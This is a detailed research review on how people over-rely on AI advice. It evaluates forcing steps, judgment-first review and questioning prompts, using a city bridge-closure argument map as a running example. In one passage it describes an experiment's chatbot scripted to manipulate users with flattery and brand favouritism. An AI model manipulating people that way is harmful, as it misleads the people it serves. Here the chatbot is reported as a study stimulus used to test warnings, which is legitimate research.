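The high scorers gained at least as much from forcing as the low scorers did, but they liked it less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. A city's most careful reviewers might therefore not welcome the extra step.

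Later papers, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, repeat the finding that people high in need for cognition benefit more from forcing. The trait may matter less in other tasks, since Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in the trait who made loan decisions with AI help.

### What later papers get wrong about the designs

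Some later papers misdescribe the 2021 designs. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes one as a choice between seeing the AI's suggestion and seeing its confidence level. None of the designs offered that choice, and the confidence level was part of a comparison design. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes forcing designs, including these three, as withholding the AI's decision while giving people explanatory information to think about. In the 2021 experiment, the explanation always appeared with the suggestion.

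The second mistake matters for argument maps, where a natural design is to show an official the premises first and hide the conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had only the photo of the meal during the wait or before the click, so the study didn't test anything like this design and isn't evidence that it works.

### Later experiments

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an incomplete explanation protects people from bad advice by making them work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them least. This fits the effort account better than the habit account, since a complete solution is easier to check.

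Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar idea with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. By design, good and bad advice were equally common. One group saw advice that stated its answer. Another saw an "implicit answer". On logic questions, this advice gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars it showed the working but left out the last calculation.

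People who had to work out the answer resisted bad advice significantly more often on both tasks. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though on the logic questions this could be chance, and they needed significantly more time. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw ordinary advice. A third group saw ordinary advice with a short reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. It had no such effect on the jar task. The finding comes from two logic questions and may not extend to others, but it suggests that a demanding step isn't always better than a simple one.

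In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, making people reply to a warning did no better than the warning alone. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative moves, such as flattery or favouring a brand. For some participants, an animated dog in the browser gave a warning when software detected such a move. Others got the warning and also had to write a reply to it. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations with no warning, 53.7% with the warning alone, and 63.0% when they also had to reply.

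The warning alone was the only condition significantly better than no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that the written reply did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message. They didn't measure attention, so this is a guess. An official who has to write a sentence about A3 could face the same problem, because she isn't looking at the other four premises while she thinks of what to write.

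Cognitive forcing has also failed in a medical setting, the field it came from. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. None of the interventions reduced the bias, and they failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary. Bias and overreliance are different measures. A biased AI errs in the same direction for a whole group of patients, but each recommendation may look plausible on its own, so thinking harder about one case might not expose the pattern.

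An earlier experiment on mental health emergencies had more success by changing how the AI gave its advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical or police help. Biased recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, people's decisions stayed unbiased, as they were without AI. By analogy, the top box of the bridge map could read "The cracks will probably reach the safety limit within two years" instead of "The city should close the old bridge to lorries". The official would have to decide what to do, but wouldn't have to complete any extra step.

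Some researchers worry that forcing can make matters worse. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles of language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions increased automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

Together, these experiments suggest that cognitive forcing often makes people follow an AI less, which helps when the AI is wrong and tends to hurt when it is right. There is only weak evidence that forcing helps people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

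### Three forcing steps for the bridge map

A designer could still adapt the idea to an argument map. The designs below are proposals based on experiments with other kinds of AI advice.

The map's branches could stay closed until the official opens them. The screen would first show only the question of whether to close the bridge to lorries. The official would click to see the AI's conclusion, then click again to open lines A and B. *Formalizing Explanation Design Through Interaction Patterns in Human-AI Decision Support* (Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard patterns for releasing explanations in stages like this, and some of those patterns include forcing functions.

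The on-demand design of 2021 hid the suggestion. Many interfaces do the reverse, showing the conclusion and folding away the reasons beneath it. An official using one of these could accept the closure without ever seeing A3. A designer could lock the "accept" button until the official has opened every branch, but this guarantees only that the boxes appeared on her screen. Closed branches also make it harder to compare lines of argument. The official is more likely to notice that A2 and B2 share a source when she can see both at once.

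The wait design delays the AI's conclusion so that, in theory, people form their own guess first and then compare the advice with it. Participants could do this in 30 seconds because a meal photo gave them all the information they needed. An official looking at an empty panel would have nothing to base a guess on. She would need the crack survey and the bypass schedule to read during the delay, which would probably have to be much longer.

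Showing her the premises during the delay is riskier. Anyone who reads A1, A2 and A3 can guess that the AI recommends closing the bridge, so hiding the conclusion would achieve little. She might already agree with the AI by the time the conclusion appears.

Computer security research offers some support for short delays. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But a security warning can point to a particular danger, while a delay doesn't show the official which premise to doubt.

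**The map could leave one link blank.** It would show line A and the conclusion, but the official would have to write down why the three premises justify closing the bridge. She might write that a bridge with cracks past the safety limit can't safely carry lorries, and then realize that lorries could perhaps cross one at a time. Filling in the blank would then have helped her notice a weak inference that she might have missed if the map had supplied the link.

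She might just as easily complete the AI's argument herself. A person asked to explain why A1, A2 and A3 support closure will usually find an explanation, and may feel more committed to the conclusion because she wrote part of the argument. Asking a neutral question, such as whether the premises are enough to justify closure, would reduce that risk.

Another difficulty appeared in the jar task used by Bo and colleagues. When the AI left out the last calculation, people's final estimates became more scattered, and some overshot the AI's figure or moved away from it, perhaps because they finished the calculation differently. An official who fills a blank link with her own reason may likewise judge an argument the AI never made. The results of De Jong and colleagues also suggest that people do better with the whole explanation, so the map should probably show the AI's version of the link after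 she writes hers.

The designer also has to choose which link to leave blank. If the survey crew misread the cracks, a blank between line A and the conclusion draws attention away from A1, where the error is. To choose well, the designer needs some idea of where the argument is weak, which confidence figures and sensitivity displays are meant to provide.

All three steps remain centred on the machine's recommendation because they explain only the machine's decision, a limit that *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* identifies in forcing designs generally. The official could open every branch, wait out the delay and fill in the blank without seeing any reason to keep the bridge open to lorries.

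### What a log of clicks can show

A person can do everything an interface requires without thinking about the advice. The official can open all the branches in two seconds, check her phone during the delay, and type "looks fine" into the blank. This becomes more likely with practice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, although changing its appearance slows the decline. The 2021 experiment took people about 15 minutes on average, so it doesn't show how an official would treat her hundredth map.

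The same review also describes evidence that people are much less likely to disregard a message if it appears at a quieter moment than if it interrupts another task. A forced question about line A would therefore probably work better after the official has finished reading that line than halfway through it.

A log can record which branches she opened, how long each stayed open, what she typed and whether she changed her decision. This can reveal some kinds of neglect. For example, if she accepted the closure without opening line A, she can't have checked A3 on the map. But if she opened line A, the log doesn't show whether she read it, understood it or doubted it.

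Time spent on a decision is an equally ambiguous sign of care. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), people predicted which university students would drop out. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 minutes for those who saw it at once, but they followed wrong predictions more often.

A real improvement can also fail to show up in logs. In the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never did. The only intervention that worked, a warning, reduced compliance by 18 points but did not significantly increase flagging, so anyone judging it by flags alone would have concluded that it failed.

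Researchers could instead ask people how hard they thought. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say there is no simple way to measure mental engagement during decisions made with a machine, and propose developing a questionnaire. But a questionnaire might miss the same things as a log. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants afterwards how aware they had been of manipulation, the answers didn't differ significantly between groups either.

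A more direct test is to give officials a mix of sound practice maps and ones with known errors, and have only some officials complete the forced step. The city could change A3 in a few maps so that it contradicts the repair schedule, and count how many officials in each group notice. The sound maps would show how many false alarms the step causes. The city could then use the click log to check whether officials who spent longer on A3 were more likely to find the error.

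## Should reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's?

In judgment-first review, the official writes down her own answer about the bridge, sees the AI's, and then decides. This records what she thought before she opened the AI's map, which a click log can't do. The "update" design in the 2021 food experiment worked this way, and so did Wang and colleagues' experiment with maps, in which everyone answered first. The experiments that varied the order used X-rays, criminal cases and medical diagnoses rather than maps.

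### What changes when the reviewer goes first

The main argument for judging first is that it reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. An official who starts from a map headed "The city should close the old bridge to lorries" may treat closure as the default and adjust too little. If she records her own judgment before seeing the map, she has to start from the crack survey and the repair schedule.

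A recorded answer also makes disagreement visible. If the reviewer wrote that closure had a 40% chance of being the right decision and the AI's estimate is 80%, she can't easily persuade herself that she agreed all along. She also has a position to defend, which helps her reject wrong advice but makes her less willing to accept correct advice.

Going first also lets a reviewer record that she doesn't know. People seem to give up this option very easily once an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their AI almost always got wrong.

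In the last experiment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI, and 1% when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised these figures only to 39% and 7%. In an earlier experiment, letting people choose whether to ask the AI raised their average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

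These experiments compared AI with no AI, so we don't know how many people would have written "I don't know" first and then adopted the wrong answer anyway. The first entry would still help the city see when an official's agreement may rest only on the AI's map, such as when she writes "don't know" for A3, the premise that repairs can't finish in time, and later accepts it.

### How far does advice move people?

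Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A reviewer who says 40%, sees advice of 80% and moves to 60% has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first answer and the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when her first answer equals the advice, because the gap she could move across is zero.

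A high weight can be reasonable. If two equally well-informed people work independently, each should move halfway towards the other's judgment. An official who hasn't read the crack survey should perhaps move further towards the judgment of an AI that has.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The average weight was 0.51. For half the images in each round, the experts had only 10 seconds per image. The average weight was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

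This experiment measured anchoring, but everyone worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's figure in the second, so the results can't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice.

The 0.51 may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later will often give a different number, with or without AI. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that leaves out the direction of the change, so it can count this ordinary variation as reliance. An expert who moved from 40% to 20% after seeing 80% would score 0.25, where the original formula gives −0.5. A second analysis, which did take direction into account, gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. But even an expert who ignores a reasonably accurate AI will tend to give a new estimate close to the AI's. No group repeated the task unaided, so we can't separate reliance from these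 other effects. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could explain part of the rise under time pressure.

The weight also doesn't show whether the advice helped. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. But in judging whether tumour cells exceeded 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, they gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times.

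### Experiments that reverse the order

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with each X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

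The AI's red flags provide evidence of anchoring. The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. The AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same for both. The judgment-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. The flag itself seems to have made radiologists more likely to report a finding, and to have had a larger effect when they saw it at the start.

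The effect almost disappeared for findings that need urgent treatment, though the team made this comparison only after seeing the main results. The radiologists may have looked harder at these findings regardless of the order.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated criminal trial in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right at that point, compared with 37% of the people who saw the AI's assessment first.

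That comparison overstates the benefit of judgment-first review, because one group had seen bad advice and the other hadn't yet. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the AI-first group judged both correctly, compared with 35% of the judgment-first group. Once the judgment-first group had seen the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43%. At the same step, 34% of the AI-first group were right, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's answer, while 32 settled on "medium", so the bad advice may have made people doubt their own judgment more often than it convinced them the AI was right.

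Earlier studies of risk assessment had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal, and report that a similar experiment by Fogliato found no difference between predicting first and seeing the algorithm's prediction first.

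Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they judged a case before or after consulting a customized version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through descriptions of real patients, and graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Those who judged first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% after. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI scored 87% by itself, so a procedure that made doctors follow it more closely was likely to score well in this test.

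The table shows how accurate people's decisions were after both groups had seen the AI's advice. The X-ray rows cover the findings that radiologists are most likely to agree on, where the right answer is most certain.

| | AI first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Dog X-rays, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Criminal case, AI wrong | 34% | 43% |
| Medical diagnosis, overall score | 85% | 82% |

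Each gap in the table is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern matches the trade-off seen with other forcing steps. Judging first should therefore look best where advice is often bad. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* fits this prediction. In that experiment, 240 trainee teachers received recommendations, half of which were misleading. The judgment-first procedure also added a commitment and a pause for review, so the order alone may not explain the benefit. In Spillner and colleagues' dropout study, however, answering first increased overreliance.

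If seeing bad advice tends to make people abandon good first answers, a city could use those first answers directly instead of asking the same people to revise them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than letting one person accept or reject the AI's advice. The paper's explanation is that people can't tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough to do better than the simpler procedure.

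For the bridge, this would mean bringing in a second official only when the first one and the AI disagree. Nobody would examine the map when the two agree, so a mistake they share, such as trusting a bad crack survey, would go unchecked.

### When the first answer is poor

A reviewer can anchor on her own first answer as easily as on the AI's. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. When they could see that the AI disagreed, they still revised only about 5% of the time. They rated the AI as useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw the AI's answer first. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they reported something that the AI hadn't flagged.

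Confidence makes people less likely to change their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* looked at 206 cases in which one of 27 people had given an answer that differed from the AI's.

In this 2026 analysis, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 36% of the time when they had the most. Confident people were still less likely to switch after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap.

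A designer can try to make reviewers more willing to change their first answer, for instance by asking for a probability instead of a verdict. Fogliato and colleagues instead suggest that anyone who disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding could be required to write down their reasons or consult a second radiologist. Little direct evidence supports either idea.

The AI can also anchor on the reviewer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each patient independently before considering the doctor's answer, but gave it that answer at the same time. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the judgment-first cases they sampled. When the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answer, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For the bridge, the AI should therefore finish its map before it receives the official's answer, because otherwise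 it may repeat her own opinion to her as if it were an independent one.

On hard questions, the reviewer may have no view worth recording. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians chose the best treatment 47% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw the AI's single recommendation, though that gain could be chance. The recommendation itself was the best treatment only 32% of the time. Physicians often turned a weak recommendation into a better treatment close to it, so seeing advice first doesn't always stop people thinking. The experiment didn't test whether recording an answer first would have helped or hindered them.

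Time also matters, according to an experiment closer to the official's job. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city council members. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, the last third, throughout, or not at all. An essay's score depended mostly on how many valid arguments and references to the documents it contained.

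| Average essay score | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between groups within the 30-minute condition were not. Late access also made the 30-minute essays more balanced than essays written with no chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot, as one would hope from judgment-first review.

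The score doesn't show who made the right decision, and a chatbot that answers questions is different from a finished map. But the result suggests that an official with ten minutes for the whole bridge case shouldn't spend most of that time forming her own view.

### What should the official write down?

Whatever the city asks for, the official should read the crack survey and the repair schedule before the AI's map. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews swayed people less when they had read the reviews first. This suggests that reading the sources first may protect her somewhat, even if she records nothing. The three options below are proposals, and none of the order experiments tested them on maps.

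The quickest judgment to record is a probability that the city should close the bridge. Comparing it with the reviewer's final figure shows how much weight she gave the AI's advice, but not her reasons. A probability can also hide a disagreement. She might favour closure because the bypass opens in spring (B1) but think that line A, the argument from the cracks, is hopeless. Her figure would then match the AI's even though she rejects half the map.

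She could instead rate each premise while the AI's ratings stay hidden. This takes longer but shows where she and the AI differ. It doesn't remove the AI's influence, because the AI chose the premises and they all support closure. Asking "How likely is it that repairs will finish within two years?" would help a little, because it is more neutral than asking her to rate "Repairs cannot finish before then." She could also rate all five premises without thinking about something the AI left out, such as whether the bypass can bear the weight of lorries.

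Drawing her own short map could expose that gap. If she writes "the bypass must be strong enough for lorries" and the AI's map has no such box, the city has found a missing premise. She might also object that lorries could cross one at a time. But this is the most demanding option for her. She has to know how to draw a map, and someone has to match her boxes to the AI's when the wording differs. Her map may also leave out things the AI was right to include.

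For routine decisions, rating the premises looks like the best compromise. Suppose the official gives A1 a probability of 0.9, A2 0.85 and A3 0.2, and then sees the AI's figures of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Their ratings are close on the cracks but differ on whether repairs can finish in time. She may know that the contractor has a crew free this autumn, or the AI may have drawn on a report of a steel shortage that she missed. Either way, the city can ring the contractor instead of arguing generally about closing the bridge.

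If she then raises A3 from 0.2 to 0.5, her weight on advice for that premise is 0.75, and a colleague can ask what changed her mind. News of a steel shortage would be a good reason. If her only reason is the AI's 0.6, she has probably anchored on it. If she had seen the 0.6 first, she might have written 0.5 straight away, and nobody would have known to ask about it.

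## Does asking reviewers to question the premises help?

If an official assigns a probability of 0.2 to A3, the premise that repairs can't finish in time, the city learns that she doubts it but not why. A prompt about the argument's content asks for more than a probability, such as what A3 assumes, what would follow if it were false, or why she believes her own figure. The evidence on such prompts comes from studies of logic statements, AI plans for writing tasks and house-price predictions, not of argument maps.

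Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested the simplest version with 210 people. Instead of explaining that a claim was true for some reason, their AI asked whether the claim followed from that reason. People spotted logically flawed statements more often with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. On a map, the same kind of question would target a link, such as whether closing the bridge follows from A1, A2 and A3. But people could also spot more flawed statements because the questions made them doubt everything. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance on the technique, warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

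### Two ways to question an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on structured AI output. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Like an argument map, a plan divides the AI's work into parts, and it can rest on an unstated assumption or leave out something vital. But its steps are actions rather than statements that can be true or false.

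The first task, a short library notice, was a warm-up with a four-step plan. The other four plans had six steps each, and three of them contained a planted error:

- **A report on user reviews of an app:** one step was to emphasize the positives, although many of the reviews were clearly negative.
- **A persuasive essay on importing prescription drugs:** no error.
- **A summary of city council minutes:** the instructions asked for action items, but the plan had no step for them.
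- **A brief for the Anne Frank House on new research into the date of her death:** the plan added irrelevant themes, such as the symbolic importance of her diary.

Each draft followed its plan, including the plan's errors. Participants read both and rated how close they were to being ready. They then completed their group's step, repeated the ratings and wrote feedback.

| Group | People | What they did before the second rating |
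|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Clicked a "Proceed" button |
| Assumptions | 45 | Opened at least one step of the plan and said what it assumed, by choosing from two AI-written options or writing their own |
| WhatIf | 50 | Chose the most critical step and wrote a few words on what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption question, then the what-if questions |

The researchers counted overreliance when someone's feedback missed a planted error, and underreliance when someone wrongly rejected a sound plan or draft.

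Ghosh and colleagues cite the 2021 food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as an earlier success for this kind of prompt, but none of the experiment's forcing designs included a question about why the AI's suggestion might be wrong.

### Assumptions beat what-ifs, but perhaps not a plain button

The Assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the WhatIf group had the highest. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the published test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. But no group differed significantly on overreliance, underreliance or accuracy of feedback from the None group, which got a "Proceed" button instead of a question. The WhatIf group's feedback was the least accurate, so part of the gap could be because the what-if questions did harm.

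The evidence for the gap is also weaker than 0.008 suggests. The test treats 285 judgments as independent, but they came from 95 people who each reviewed three faulty plans, and someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, but because some dropped out, 60 finished in None and only 45 in Assumptions. If the least patient people left the Assumptions group, those who stayed would look unusually careful. The questions probably weren't why people left, since 59 finished in Both, which included the same questions.

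People in the Assumptions group did change their readiness ratings significantly more often than people in None. But changing a rating doesn't necessarily mean someone caught an error, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between people and tasks.

Participants did not rate WhatIf significantly more helpful than Assumptions, so the ratings don't firmly support Ghosh and colleagues' claim that participants found WhatIf more helpful even though it worked less well. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds of question, six liked Assumptions best and four preferred WhatIf.

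Participants rated Both as significantly more helpful than either question alone, but it did not produce better feedback than Assumptions, and people found its questions significantly more demanding. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts in a row may divide a reviewer's attention too much. The gap in accuracy between Both and Assumptions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a second question does harm, but it gives a designer little reason to add one.

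### An appendix that contradicts the main results

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to allow for differences between people and tasks, and its results put the groups in the opposite order from the raw results. The model's estimated odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high in the Assumptions group as in None (p = 0.002). Taken literally, this means that the Assumptions questions, which did best in the raw results, made people much less accurate. The last column of the table shows what the figures would be if the model had accidentally predicted mistakes instead of accurate answers.

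| Group | Rank for accuracy in the raw results | Accuracy in the model, as published | Accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| WhatIf | 4th | 58% | 42% |

A coding mistake of this kind is the most likely explanation. In the raw results, people were less accurate on the three plans with errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. The model also implies that people who score high on open-minded thinking are worse at reviewing, which would be strange. Ghosh and colleagues call the Assumptions group the least accurate, but also conclude that the assumption questions made people less likely to be wrong about whether a plan had an error. Reversing the coding would make people high in need for cognition slightly less accurate, which fits this explanation less well, though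 that result was not significant.

If the model did predict mistakes, then Assumptions did significantly better than None, which the raw comparison didn't show. But the appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison, corrected for multiple comparisons. Even a strict correction for all six pairs of groups would raise the first p-value only from 0.002 to about 0.012, so the two are hard to reconcile.

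Until the researchers correct the appendix or release their data, it is safer to rely on the raw comparisons. They suggest that assumption questions work better than what-if questions for plans like these, but they don't establish whether assumption questions work better than no questions.

### Why might naming an assumption work better?

Ghosh and colleagues think assumptions are easier to find because each step already contains them, while a what-if question makes people imagine a change and follow its consequences through the whole plan. Their data support this only weakly. People rated the assumption questions as less demanding than the what-if questions, but the difference wasn't significant. Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the four groups either.

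The two questions didn't clearly produce different kinds of thinking either. When participants described how the questions had affected them, the Assumptions group most often showed signs of testing hypotheses, and the WhatIf group most often showed signs of analysing arguments. The researchers had intended the opposite, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Perhaps a what-if question helps reviewers find steps that matter, while an assumption question can help them find steps that are wrong. If the official asks what would happen if A3 failed, she learns that line A would fail too, which is useful but gives her no reason to think A3 is false. If she asks what A3 assumes, she may realize that the estimate depends on a single repair crew, and she can call the contractor to ask about a second one.

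Some of the data fit this explanation. People in the WhatIf group tended to pick steps that were central to the task, but a central step isn't necessarily faulty. In the council task the error was a missing step, so nobody could pick it from the list. Comparing people who chose a faulty step with people who chose a sound one would be a better test, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't publish that comparison. If the explanation is right, what-if questions might work better when software directs them at a premise that is already in doubt.

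The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with assumptions. The Assumptions group could answer by clicking and examined more than one step on average, while the WhatIf group had to write about a single step. In the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, making people write a reply did no better than a plain warning, so having to write may be part of the problem.

### When the AI writes the answer options

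The most serious difference between the groups is that the Assumptions group received hints. GPT-4o wrote the two options for each step, and some of them came close to naming the planted error. In the council task, the plan left out action items. Its last step was to mention the closing thanks, and anyone who opened that step saw the option that executives don't need to focus on action items. For the app reviews, an option under the faulty step referred to a balanced view of positives and negatives, which the draft badly lacked. The WhatIf group saw only the list of steps and an empty box.

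The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of thinking about assumptions from the effect of reading a clue. A fairer test would include a group that answers the assumption question with no options to choose from.

Clues may still be useful. *It makes you think* (2025) describes a system that shows AI-written critiques and alternatives beside an AI's suggestions for drawing up a shortlist. In a study with 24 people, the critiques led participants to reflect on the suggestions and their own thinking. These findings were qualitative, so they don't show whether anyone's shortlist improved.

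Options can also lead a reviewer towards approval. In the sound plan for the drug essay, the last step was a call to action. Participants could choose between the sensible idea that a call to action motivates support and the absurd idea that a conclusion should repeat the whole essay word for word. Someone who rejects the absurd option may feel she has examined the step when she has only agreed with it.

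Some options were wrong. One for the app report mentioned a 300-word limit, but the task had no such limit and the draft ran to 521 words. A reviewer who trusted that option might have wrongly flagged the draft as too long.

The hints would probably be worse for an AI's genuine mistakes. In the experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o what kind of error to put in each faulty plan. An AI that overlooks the strength of the bypass when it draws the bridge map may well overlook it again when it writes options for B1, the premise that the bypass opens by spring. So the official should write down what B1 assumes before she sees any options. The AI's list could then remind her of something she missed without limiting what she considers.

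### Questions about the reviewer's own reasoning

An AI can also question the reviewer's argument instead of its own. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 402 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person saw eight features of a house, such as its living area and kitchen quality, then gave an answer, picked the features that led them to it and rated their confidence.

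For one group, the system then looked for weaknesses in the person's argument. It calculated the probability of their answer from the features they had picked, and then added or removed one feature at a time. For an added feature, the calculation was:

change = P(answer, given the chosen features and one more) − P(answer, given the chosen features)

Suppose someone answers "high" because of the living area and the kitchen, and the model's probability for that answer is 0.60. Adding the age of the house lowers it by 0.10, to 0.50. The system treated any change of more than 0.04 in either direction as a gap in the argument, so the next question would be how considering the age would change their confidence. The system showed its own estimate and a figure from past sales only after they had answered this question. Its next questions were about any feature they had chosen that weakened their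 case, and about the best argument for a different price.

Other people worked alone, saw a direct recommendation with an explanation, or saw evidence for and against each price without a recommendation. The AI was right about 80% of the houses. All four differences in the table are statistically significant.

| | Direct recommendation | Questions about the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 67.0% | 54.3% |
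| Underreliance | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell by only about 5 points, so the questions mainly made people agree with the AI less often and only slightly improved their ability to tell when it was right. Over ten houses, the questions prevented about 0.25 agreements with a wrong prediction and caused about 0.6 disagreements with a right one. They didn't make people more accurate. People who saw direct recommendations were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but people who answered the questions were not.

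The questioning system never showed the AI's own answer, so "overreliance" here means ending up with the same wrong answer the AI would have given. Hiding the answer may explain part of the fall in overreliance, but it probably doesn't explain all of people's reluctance to switch, because the group that saw evidence for and against each price didn't see the AI's answer either and still switched to it 39.3% of the time.

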